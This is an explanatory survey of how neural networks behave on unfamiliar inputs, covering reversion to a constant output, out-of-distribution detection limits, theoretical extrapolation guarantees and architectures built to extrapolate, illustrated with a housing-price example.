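There was already evidence that neural networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that a digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, but it was more confident on a randomly chosen digit than on a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. Classifiers of photographs, film reviews and news stories showed the same tendency.

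Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, proposed a more general pattern. They found that as images and texts become more unusual, a network's predictions tend to approach the optimal constant solution (OCS), the single output that minimises average training loss when the network ignores the input. The OCS depends on the loss function:

- With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, it is the share of each class in the training data.
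- With squared error, it is the average training output.
- With Gaussian likelihood, where the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation, it is the mean and standard deviation of all the training outputs.

For the agency's sales, the last of these would be roughly €270,000 and €60,000 for every home. Reverting to the OCS is cautious only if the OCS is cautious. If 95% of a classifier's training images show cats, its OCS is to predict "cat" with 95% confidence.

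Kang and colleagues trained networks with these three losses on eight datasets. Five contained photographs to classify, one contained Amazon reviews, and two required the network to predict a number, such as a person's age from an image of their face. The test inputs differed from the training inputs. They included sketches instead of photographs, new kinds of animal within a known class, blurred faces, and skin images from other countries.

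To score how unusual a test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The score was the average probability that this classifier gave to the correct answer on the test set, so 0.5 meant it could not tell them apart and 1 meant it always could. They measured how far the neural network's predictions were from the OCS by squared difference or by KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Predictions were closer to the OCS on test sets with higher scores, fairly consistently across datasets, losses and architectures.

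The standard deviations predicted by the networks with Gaussian likelihood grew, which rules out the simpler explanation that all the outputs shrink towards zero. The Amazon result is weaker evidence, because the unusual test set contained only reviews that the network had misclassified, and Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that misclassified inputs tend to have lower confidence anyway.

The drift also often stops well short of the OCS. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on pictures of house numbers and 0.76 on CIFAR-100. For ten equally common classes, the OCS assigns each a probability of 0.10.

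Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. When they made adversarial changes to images of digits, which are small changes chosen to make the classifier fail, its predictions moved away from the OCS although the images were more unusual. The other exception was the network that estimates age, whose predictions approached the OCS when they blurred the faces but moved away when they added speckled noise. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

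### Why unfamiliar inputs produce weak signals

Kang and colleagues' explanation is based on how a layer's weights fit the signals that reach it. Suppose a unit has weights (3, 0) and a constant of 1. The signal (2, 0) produces 6 + 1 = 7. The signal (0, 2) is just as large but points in a direction where the weight is 0, so it produces only the constant, 0 + 1 = 1.

Trained weights tend to respond to a few directions, and signals from training inputs mostly lie along them. Signals from unfamiliar inputs do so less, so they shrink as they pass through the layers, and the network's constants increasingly determine the output. The researchers measured this shrinkage in networks trained on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, including some with batch or layer normalisation. When they set the signal at a late layer to zero, leaving only the constants, the output was close to the optimal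 constant solution (OCS).

They also proved a version of this for deep ReLU networks that have no bias terms before the output. Under their assumptions, the trained weights in each layer respond almost entirely to a single direction. An unfamiliar input that has almost no component along that direction in even one layer produces a very small final signal. The output bias is proportional to the sum of the labels, +1 or −1, of the training examples with the smallest margins, so it matches the OCS only if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

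### How both findings can be true

In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies every internal signal by 10, while replacing the input with an unfamiliar one of the same size tends to shrink the later signals. Both effects can occur in one network. Suppose an unfamiliar photograph produces a final signal a fifth as large as usual, so the prediction is close to the constant. Multiplying the pixel values by 50 makes the signal ten times the usual size, and the confidence approaches 1. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' theory, which assumes inputs of limited size.

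*Exactness at Inference* reconciles the findings differently. It applies the claim of diverging outputs only to regression networks without normalisation, partly because softmax probabilities cannot grow without limit. But those probabilities can still approach 1, so the limit does not prevent overconfidence.

Neither result covers every unfamiliar input:

- Adversarial images are of ordinary size but can produce strong signals. After an algorithm had altered noise images to raise the confidence of Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, the average confidence was 1.000.
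- An unfamiliar input can share its features with a known class, as the dogs did in the airplane, cat and truck network, so its signals need not be weak.
- If an input has only a few features and is moderately far from the data, the theorem doesn't say how high the confidence will be, and Kang and colleagues studied only images and text. A classifier that judges whether a home of 400 square metres will sell for more than €300,000 is such a case.
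- Layer normalisation can keep a network's scores bounded, so that Hein and colleagues' proof no longer applies. The confidence then has a ceiling below 1, but the ceiling could be 0.999.

### Making the constant a safe answer

If a network tends to revert to its optimal constant solution (OCS), we can choose the loss so that the OCS leads to a safe action. Kang and colleagues tried this on a task where a correct label earned +1, a wrong one −4, and abstaining 0. They trained a network to predict the reward for each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming a given class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the predictions revert to the OCS, the predicted reward for each class approaches −3.5, and abstaining, at 0, becomes the best option.

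On four image datasets, this network abstained more often as the images became more unusual. It received about as much reward as an ordinary classifier on familiar images and increasingly more on unfamiliar ones. The ordinary classifier was a weak baseline because its training gave it no reason to abstain. A fairer baseline would abstain whenever its confidence was below 0.8, the point at which a guess has an expected reward of zero. The researchers also included a classifier with the best possible threshold, but they calibrated it on the unfamiliar images themselves, so it served as an upper limit.

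Language models have a different default. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which was trained first on a broad collection of text (pretraining) and then on examples of a specific task (finetuning). They called a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model answered it badly. In one experiment, they finetuned the model on multiple-choice questions, and the correct answers to the unfamiliar ones were always B or C, in equal shares. The more unfamiliar a new question was, the closer the model's answers came to an even split between B and C. This default came only from the unfamiliar finetuning examples, whereas the OCS reflects all the training data.

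The same held for trivia questions. A model finetuned to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Another model was finetuned on equally many such answers, but spread across familiar and unfamiliar questions, and how often it answered "I don't know" did not depend on familiarity.

The model's behavior on unfamiliar questions also depended on the rewards. It guessed when a correct answer earned +2 and both a wrong answer and declining earned −3, but it declined when declining earned 0 instead. With four options, a random guess earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0.

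### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel's method, now the standard baseline, treats an input as unfamiliar if the network's confidence on it is low. The method can work even when confidence on unfamiliar inputs is high, as long as confidence on familiar inputs is higher. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, and the method detected them with an AUROC of 0.95. The method was much worse when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. A network that labelled parts of speech in newspaper text had an average confidence of 93% on words from blogs, and the AUROC was 0.61.

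*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Its uncertainty therefore grows with an input's distance from the training data, measured in the network's features. This works only if the features keep remote inputs apart from familiar ones, so SNGP also limits how far each earlier layer can stretch its input, which roughly preserves distances. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes SNGP as one of the strongest methods that use a single network. SNGP matches a deep ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks, with close to the computation of one network. However, it does not capture the disagreement between different networks that fit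 the data equally well.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, instead give the last layer's weights a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. If φ is the list of features that the last layer receives, averaging over the weights gives a two-class network an approximate confidence of

σ( |μ·φ| / √(1 + (π/8)·φᵀΣφ) )

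where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). When φ becomes very large, the numerator and the square root grow at the same rate, so the confidence levels off. The table continues the two-class example, with a single feature equal to the scale and a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5.

| Scale | Ordinary network | Scores divided by 10 | Uncertain last-layer weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
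| 10 | 0.993 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.83 |

If the weight's standard deviation were 0.1, the limit would be 0.9997. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a wider prior on the weights lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar inputs. Their theorem covers only two classes, though their experiments with more classes gave similar results.

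Li and colleagues, who trained the airplane, cat and truck network, argue that all such methods measure the wrong thing. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits, so it can be high for an ambiguous but familiar photograph and low for an unfamiliar one that resembles a known class. They also trained a linear detector on the features of four ImageNet networks, using both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even this detector could not clearly separate the two groups on the hardest dataset. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of a standard distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

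### What a detector can learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that no algorithm trained only on familiar data can, as its training sample grows, approach the best possible detector for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends one from 2022.

One obstacle to detecting unfamiliar inputs is that they can overlap with familiar ones. Suppose the agency's usual homes are spread evenly from 50 to 150 square metres, and those from its new suburban office evenly from 120 to 150. A home of 130 square metres could come from either group. A detector would make the fewest mistakes by labelling it unfamiliar only if more than about 23% of new sales come from the suburb, but the agency can't estimate that share from its old sales.

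Fang and colleagues prove that, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detectors based on fully connected networks can learn to tell them apart in general only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital photographs is finite, but even for images as small as CIFAR-10's, it has more than 7,000 digits. They conclude that we should not expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

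*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened the negative result. It showed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even with no limit on the type of detector and even if the number of examples needed may depend on the distributions. Detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates the two kinds of input. If that distance is 10 square metres, the agency can accept every home whose size differs from that of a past sale by less than 10 square metres and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar home, and it will wrongly reject fewer and fewer familiar ones as its sample grows. With many features, it would need far more sales to cover the familiar region.

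### Recent benchmark results

Tests on ImageNet now separate "near" unfamiliar images, whose subjects resemble the known classes, from "far" ones such as textures. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports that, across three networks, the softmax baseline had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77 on near images and 0.85 to 0.86 on far ones. Adding the paper's own score raised these ranges to 0.78 to 0.80 on near images and 0.88 to 0.90 on far ones. For one network, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 82% of near unfamiliar images with the baseline and 69% with the added score.

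A detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) that uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, had an AUROC of 0.97 on textures but only 0.84 on a set of near images. Some published scores for near images may be too high because, according to *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), some tests label a class as unfamiliar although it was in the data used to fit the detector.

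*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many uncertainty methods on two tasks, using the same type of ImageNet network. On the first task, choosing which familiar images to leave unanswered to avoid errors, a single ordinary network was hard to beat. On the second, detecting images very unlike the training data, deep ensembles and several other methods were clearly better than the single network. Evidential methods, which train one network to output its uncertainty about the class probabilities, did worse than the single network on the first task and were among the worst on the second.

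## What assumptions make guarantees outside the training data possible?

A detector can flag a home of 400 square metres as unfamiliar, but it doesn't limit the error in the model's predicted price. Several theorems do limit the error on unfamiliar inputs, but each needs an assumption that connects the training data to those inputs. Some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others.

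### Overlap between old and new inputs

If covariate shift holds and the test density is at most B times the training density at every input, then the average error on the test distribution is at most B times the average error on the training distribution. This is because the average weights the error at each input by its density, and no weight grows by more than a factor of B.

The agency's suburban homes, spread evenly from 120 to 150 square metres, have a density of about 0.033, compared with 0.01 for its old homes, so B is 3.3. If the model's typical error (the root of the average squared error) on old homes is €15,000, its typical error in the suburb is at most €15,000 × √3.3, or about €27,000. The error reaches this limit if all the model's errors on old homes were on large ones.

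If one old sale in 10,000 was a villa of 350 to 450 square metres and a new office sells only such villas, B is 10,000 and the limit on the typical error is €1.5 million. If the old office could never have sold such a villa, the training density for these villas is zero and B is infinite.

Dong and Ma (2022) note in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* that if the model can be any bounded function, the worst possible ratio of test error to training error is this density ratio. A smaller factor therefore requires an assumption about the function itself.

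The agency can estimate B without any new prices by comparing the sizes of old and new homes. With dozens of features this becomes hard, because few homes lie near any given combination of values. The agency can't check whether covariate shift holds without some new prices.

### A bound that depends on the class of models

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that can be finite without overlap. It covers yes-or-no classifiers from a fixed class, such as all rules of the form "the home will sell for more than €300,000 if it measures more than t square metres". For every classifier h in the class,

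test error(h) ≤ training error(h) + ½d + λ

Both errors are error rates over a whole distribution.

- The divergence d compares how often classifiers disagree. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of the training distribution and some share of the test distribution. The largest gap between these shares, over all pairs, is ½d.
- The joint error λ is the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single classifier in the class achieves.

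To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the test distribution, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher on the test distribution than on the training distribution. On the training distribution, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½d gives the bound.

Two threshold rules disagree on the homes between their thresholds. The interval from 120 to 150 square metres contains 30% of the old homes and all the suburban ones, so ½d is 0.7. If a rule is wrong on 5% of old homes, the bound on its error in the suburb is 75% plus λ, while the overlap bound is 17%.

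The new bound is better than the overlap bound when the old and new inputs are finely mixed but never coincide. Suppose the old homes have the 50 odd sizes from 51 to 149, the new ones have the 50 even sizes from 52 to 150, and all sizes are equally common. The overlap bound is infinite. But any interval contains at most one more size of one kind than of the other, so ½d is only 1/50, or 0.02. If one threshold works well for both groups, λ is small and the new bound is useful.

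The agency can estimate the divergence d from home sizes alone. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, since d is small if even the best classifier does badly. Finding the best classifier usually takes too much computation, so in practice people approximate it. The estimate also needs a lot of data. With 1,000 homes from each place and threshold rules, the correction for sampling error is about 0.55 at 95% confidence.

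Estimating λ requires labels from the test distribution. About two-thirds of the bounds that Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) tabulate in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* contain a term that nobody can estimate in this setting.

### Why covariate shift is not enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that neither a better algorithm nor the assumption of covariate shift removes the need for any of these terms. In their setting, the learner has labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled ones from the test distribution.

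Their first theorem is that covariate shift and a small λ do not suffice. Suppose that among the old homes, those up to 144 square metres sold for less than €300,000, those from 144 to 148 for more, and those from 148 to 150 for less again. The new homes all measure between 148 and 150, and none has exactly the same size as an old one. There are two possibilities:

- If the new homes sell for less than €300,000, the rule that always predicts "less" is wrong on 4% of old homes and no new ones.
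- If the new homes sell for more, the rule with a threshold at 144 is wrong on 2% of old homes and no new ones.

In both cases λ is small, and covariate shift holds because no size appears in both groups. The learner also sees the same data in both cases. Any prediction it makes for a new home is right in one case and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or higher.

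This example also shows that re-weighting, a popular remedy, can make predictions worse. Re-weighting gives more influence to the training examples that resemble the test inputs, here the old homes of 148 to 150 square metres. It therefore chooses the rule that always predicts "less", which is right in the first case but wrong about every new home in the second. Ordinary training chooses the threshold at 144, which makes fewer errors on the old homes but is wrong about every new home in the first case and right in the second.

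The second theorem is that covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough either. In the example with odd and even sizes, every odd home might sell for more than €300,000 and every even one for less. Covariate shift still holds and ½d is still 0.02, but a rule that fits the odd homes perfectly is wrong about all the even ones, and λ is 1.

Both examples depend on homes of almost equal size having opposite labels. Assumptions that rule this out can make learning possible, but it may take many examples. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions the number needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, though most of the examples can be unlabelled.

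### A limit on the slope

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its outputs at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. Suppose L is 0.5 and the last observation is exactly 2 at x = 1. Since x = 4 is a distance of 3 from x = 1, the function's value there differs from 2 by at most 1.5, so it lies between 0.5 and 3.5.

Each observation gives such an interval, and the true value lies in all of them. Beyond the last observation, the interval's width is 2L times the distance from that observation. The width is 3 in this example and would be 30 at x = 31. When the function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) applies the same limit to each part, so the uncertainty depends on the distance in each feature.

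Data can rule out a value of the Lipschitz constant L but can't confirm one, because the function may be steeper where there are no observations. Two noise-free observations rule out L if their values differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs. Data also can't confirm the norm that the RKHS bound needs.

### Derivatives no more extreme than those observed

In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) assume that, in every direction, the function's derivative of some chosen order q stays between the smallest and largest values it takes inside the support, so the limits come from the data.

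For q = 1, this limits the slope from above and below. If prices inside the agency's range rise by between €2,000 and €4,000 per square metre and a home of 150 square metres costs €450,000, a home of 400 square metres must cost between €950,000 and €1.45 million. A Lipschitz limit of €4,000 per square metre would also allow prices to fall, so the interval would start below zero.

For higher orders, the method uses Taylor's theorem, which writes a function's value at a new point in terms of its derivatives at a known point plus a remainder. Only the remainder depends on how the function behaves outside the support, and the assumption limits it. Each point of the support gives a lower and an upper bound on the value at the new point, and the method keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that every function that satisfies the assumption and matches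 the data distribution lies between these bounds. They also prove that such functions come arbitrarily close to the bounds if the input space is closed and bounded.

The choice of q matters. Suppose we know x² between −3 and 3 and want its value at 6.

- With q = 1, the slopes inside the range run from −6 to 6, so the bounds at 6 are 9 − 18 = −9 and 9 + 18 = 27. The true value is 36. The assumption fails because x² gets steeper outside the range.
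- With q = 2, the second derivative is 2 everywhere, so both bounds equal 9 + 6·3 + 3² = 36.

For an exponential curve no order works, because every derivative keeps growing.

The method can estimate the range of derivatives inside the support, and the estimated bounds converge to the true ones as the data grow. It can be added to any existing estimate of the function and does not require knowing where the support ends. But the assumption that derivatives outside the support stay within this range cannot be checked, and the bounds can be far too narrow. If the agency's prices follow a perfect line of €3,000 per square metre, the smallest and largest slopes are equal, so both bounds are €1.2 million for a home of 400 square metres. A price curve that goes flat at 150 square metres would violate the assumption, but this could not be detected from sales of smaller homes.

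### Very smooth functions

A function is holomorphic if it extends to complex numbers and has a derivative there, which makes it equal to a power series around every point. Two holomorphic functions that agree exactly on an interval agree everywhere. If they only nearly agree on the interval, they can differ greatly elsewhere. For example, the sine wave and its polynomial approximation are both holomorphic and almost equal between −π and π, but far apart at 3π.

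Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, found conditions under which extrapolation of such functions is stable, meaning that small errors in the data cause only small errors in the prediction. The training inputs are spread evenly over a box in which each input runs from −1 to 1, and the test inputs can have any distribution on a box that runs from −ω to ω, with ω above 1. With m training examples and no noise, the largest error on the wider box shrinks at least as fast as

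(m / log⁴ m)^(1 − 1/p)

up to a constant factor. The number p is between 0 and 1, and a smaller p means faster convergence. The main condition is

(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) · (b₁ + b₂ + …) < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

Here bᵢ is smaller when the function is smoother in input i, and ε is a fixed constant. With p = ½, the error shrinks almost in proportion to 1/m, and going 10% beyond the training box requires the sum of the bᵢ to be below about 0.36ε. Doubling the box requires a much smoother function, with the sum below about 0.02ε.

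Earlier bounds for mildly smooth functions add a penalty for the distance between the training and test distributions, and that penalty doesn't shrink with more data. Here the error goes to zero even if every test input lies outside the training box. The box can also be wider in some inputs than in others. If the function depends more and more smoothly on later inputs, the allowed range for those inputs can grow without limit.

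The theorems cover polynomials and a family of tanh networks built to imitate them, so they don't guarantee the same for every network people train. In experiments with an ordinary fully connected network that learned a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, the error outside the training range also fell as the amount of training data grew, but more slowly than the error inside it.

No finite sample can show that a function is holomorphic, so the evidence usually comes from mathematics. For example, the solutions of many families of differential equations are provably holomorphic in their parameters. House prices aren't known to follow equations of this kind. Training doesn't require the values of bᵢ, but calculating how far the guarantee extends does.

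### Features that contribute separately

If the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a model can predict the output for combinations of feature values that it has never seen. Suppose that small flats cost €300,000 in the centre and €200,000 in the suburb, and that large homes, which appear in the training data only in the suburb, cost €450,000 there. If size and location contribute separately to the price, the centre adds €100,000, so a large home there costs €550,000.

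This works only if the training data link the categories. If the agency had sold only small flats in the centre and large homes in the suburb, we could add €50,000 to the contribution of "large" and subtract it from that of "suburb" without changing any training prediction. But the predicted price of a large home in the centre would rise by €50,000.

Dong and Ma prove this for two features with finitely many values each. Their graph joins a value of one feature to a value of the other whenever the two occur together in training. If the graph is connected, and every value in the test distribution also occurs in training, the average squared gap between any two additive functions is at most a finite factor larger on the test distribution than on the training distribution. If the true function is additive, this bound applies to the error of any additive model.

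Dong and Ma have a similar result for the case where every pair of features has a joint normal distribution in training and each feature separately has the same distribution in training and testing. The factor is at most d/λ_min, where d is the number of features and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. For two features with a correlation of 0.5, the bound is 2/0.5 = 4, and with a correlation of 0.9 it is 2/0.1 = 20. Their example is a model trained to predict lightning storms from weather data on the west coast of the United States, where the rainy season is cold, and then used on the east coast, where rain and cold are less correlated.

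The agency can check the graph and the correlations from the inputs alone, but it can test additivity only on combinations it has seen. The three prices above fit the additive rule perfectly, but they also fit a rule in which a central location multiplies the price by 1.5. That rule gives €675,000 for the large home in the centre.

### Noise before the nonlinearity

Regression models usually add noise to the function's output, Y = g(X) + η. *Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) studies models that add it to the input, Y = g(X + η), where g is always increasing or always decreasing. In these models, the scatter of the outputs near the edge of the data gives information about g beyond that edge.

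Suppose buyers respond to how large a home feels, which is its floor area plus a random amount with a median of zero, and that price is an increasing function g of felt size. If 10% of homes feel more than 20 square metres larger than they are, the 90th percentile of prices for homes of 120 square metres is g(140), which is also the median price for homes of 140. The agency can find the figure of 20 by matching such percentiles with median prices in its data. The 90th percentile for homes of 150 square metres is then g(170), which is the median price for homes of 170, although the agency has sold none of that size.

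If noise were added to the output, the 90th percentile at 150 would be g(150) plus a constant, which gives no information about g(170). Shen and Meinshausen prove that when noise is added to the input, the distribution of outputs inside the support determines the distribution everywhere, provided that g is strictly monotone and twice differentiable and the noise has no upper or lower limit. When noise is added to the output, models that agree inside the support can differ by any amount outside it.

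To use this information, a model must learn the whole distribution of outputs at each input and not only the average. Engression trains a neural network g(x, ε) with a random input ε to minimise

average of |Y − g(X, ε)| − ½ · average of |g(X, ε) − g(X, ε′)|

where ε and ε′ are independent draws. The first term pulls the network's samples towards the data, and the second keeps them from collapsing to a single value.

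Shen and Meinshausen tested this on air-quality measurements, predicting one pollutant from another. They trained networks of three to nine layers on the lowest quarter of the input values, with ten random starts each. Ordinary regression and engression fitted the training range about equally well. Beyond that range, the ordinary networks' predictions scattered widely, while engression's stayed accurate for some distance and then drifted moderately.

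In practice, that distance is limited because a finite sample contains only moderate noise. To learn the price of a 400-square-metre home this way, the agency would need data on 150-square-metre homes that felt as large as 400 square metres.

The assumption can be partly checked. Noise on the input shifts the curve of 90th percentiles sideways from the curve of medians, while noise on the output shifts it upwards. On a straight line the two shifts look the same. If prices follow a straight line up to 150 square metres and then go flat, with noise on the output, a straight line with noise on the input fits the agency's data just as well. Engression would then wrongly continue the line. Aguilar and colleagues call two such models observationally equivalent.

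*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) uses the same idea to predict the joint effect of features whose separate effects don't simply add up. The training data vary one feature at a time, as when a laboratory tests each drug alone, and the model then predicts the drugs' joint effect. The model adds a few nonlinear functions of weighted sums of the features to the features' separate contributions, with noise added to the input of each function. Under the paper's assumptions, including that the interaction part always rises or always falls with the noise, single-drug data determine the response to every combination of doses within the tested ranges. Neither the paper's neural-network implementation nor the original engression software enforces all these assumptions.

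### Declining to answer

The guarantees so far limit the error of every prediction. A learner can also guarantee the predictions it makes by declining to predict on some inputs. In "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, the learner keeps a set of hypotheses that are consistent with the data. If they all make the same prediction for an input, the learner outputs that prediction. Otherwise, it outputs "I don't know" and receives the correct answer.

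Suppose there are N hypotheses, one of them is exactly right, and answers contain no noise. The learner answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree, so it never makes an error. When they disagree, it declines and is told the correct answer, which eliminates at least one hypothesis, so it can decline at most N − 1 times. The proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so it holds outside the support of the training distribution, even if an opponent chooses the inputs.

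If the agency's learner considers only two hypotheses, that prices rise by €3,000 per square metre at every size or that they stop rising at 150 square metres, it would price a home of 97 square metres because both hypotheses give the same answer. It would decline to price a home of 400 square metres because they give different answers. The sale of a single villa larger than 150 square metres would show which hypothesis is right.

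Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, propose research on systems that flag such ambiguities and refer them to a person. They illustrate the problem with an old parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise brightness instead. A KWIK ("knows what it knows") learner with one hypothesis about tanks and another about brightness would refer a bright picture of an American tank to a person, because the two hypotheses would classify it differently.

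The guarantee holds only if the set contains the correct hypothesis. If it doesn't, the data may eventually rule out every hypothesis, but until then the remaining ones may agree on a wrong answer. Taylor and colleagues add that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple sets, such as small finite ones or linear functions of a few features. In a version that doesn't require the set to contain the correct hypothesis, the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of features, even for linear functions.

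A larger set of candidate functions is more likely to contain the true one, but it makes the learner decline to predict more often. If the agency's learner considered every ReLU network that fits the 1,000 sales, it would decline to price any home above 150 square metres, because the prices those networks predict can rise or fall at any rate above that size.

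## Can the right architecture make a network extrapolate?

A designer can build an assumption about the true function into the network. A plain ReLU network continues in straight lines beyond its data, which is wrong for most nonlinear targets. Xu and colleagues hypothesise that a network can extrapolate such a target if its designer builds the nonlinear steps into the architecture or the input features, so that training only has to find the linear steps.

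### Minimum or sum

Their leading example is finding the shortest route through a graph, which is a set of nodes connected by edges of different lengths. The Bellman-Ford algorithm repeats one rule:

distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the edge from v to u)

Suppose node u has two neighbours. One is at distance 3 from the start, with an edge of length 4 to u, and the other is at distance 5, with an edge of length 1. The two routes have lengths 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 1 = 6, so the distance to u is 6.

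In a graph neural network, each node stores some numbers. In every round, a small feedforward network, the module, computes a message from each neighbour, and the node combines the messages. To find shortest paths, the node can take the minimum of the messages, so the module only has to add a distance and an edge length. This sum is a linear function, which ReLU networks can extrapolate when the training data cover enough directions.

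If the node adds up the messages instead, the same module gives 7 + 6 = 13. To get close to 6, the modules have to learn nonlinear functions. For instance, one module could turn each route length r into 10⁻ʳ, and the next could take minus the base-10 logarithm of the sum, which gives 5.96. Modules can approximate these functions inside the training range, but not far beyond it.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea on three tasks. A node's degree is its number of neighbours.

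| Task | Training data | Test data | What they built in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree in a graph | 20 to 30 nodes | 50 to 100 nodes | A maximum over nodes instead of a sum |
| Length of the shortest path | 20 to 40 nodes, edge lengths 1 to 5 | 50 to 70 nodes, edge lengths up to 10 | A minimum over neighbours instead of a sum |
| Motion of three bodies under gravity | Distances of at least 30 metres, central mass 100 kg | Distances of 1 to 20 metres, or masses up to twice as large | A gravity term as an input feature |

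In all three, the change greatly reduced the average percentage error on the unfamiliar data and made less difference on familiar data.

The training graphs mattered too. Xu and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide one-layer network with a maximum learns to compute a graph's highest degree exactly if the training graphs are varied enough. Cycles are not, because every node in a cycle has two neighbours, and networks trained on cycles had larger errors. But the condition is not necessary. Complete graphs, where every node is connected to every other, fail it because their highest and lowest degrees are always equal, yet networks trained on them extrapolated well.

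The shortest-path test was also easier than the size of the graphs suggests. Every path had at most three edges, and the network always ran three rounds. A path of 20 edges would need 20 rounds.

In the gravity task, the new feature was the mass of the other body times its relative position, divided by the cube of the distance. This feature is computed entirely from the existing inputs, and it is Newton's law of gravity up to a constant. The network then only has to add up the pulls, multiply by a constant and add the current velocity, which are all linear steps.

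### Inputs longer than those in training

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or digits. At each position, its attention heads select information from earlier positions, and a position encoding marks where each token is. The same weights can process a sequence of any length, so a transformer trained on sequences of 50 tokens usually also produces an answer for 100. Length generalisation means that its answers remain correct on sequences longer than those it was trained on.

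To predict when this happens, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, used RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. It has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. They restricted it further to RASP-L, in which a program can compare positions or move one step along but can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. Under their conjecture, a transformer that has learned its training data almost perfectly is likely to handle longer inputs if

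- one transformer can solve the task at every length,
- a short RASP-L program solves the task, and
- the training data are so varied that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

They wrote short programs for four tasks and found none for three others.

| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at twice the training length |
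| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | 50% median accuracy at length 60 after training up to length 10 |
| Copy symbols that are all different | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Copy a string of two repeating symbols | No | Failed |
| Add two numbers | No | At chance when five or more tokens longer |
| Decide whether the number of 1s is even (parity) | No | At chance when five or more tokens longer |

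If all the symbols in a copying task are different, the transformer can search the input for the symbol it has just written and write the one that follows. If the task uses only two different symbols, many positions match, so the transformer has to keep track of its exact place.

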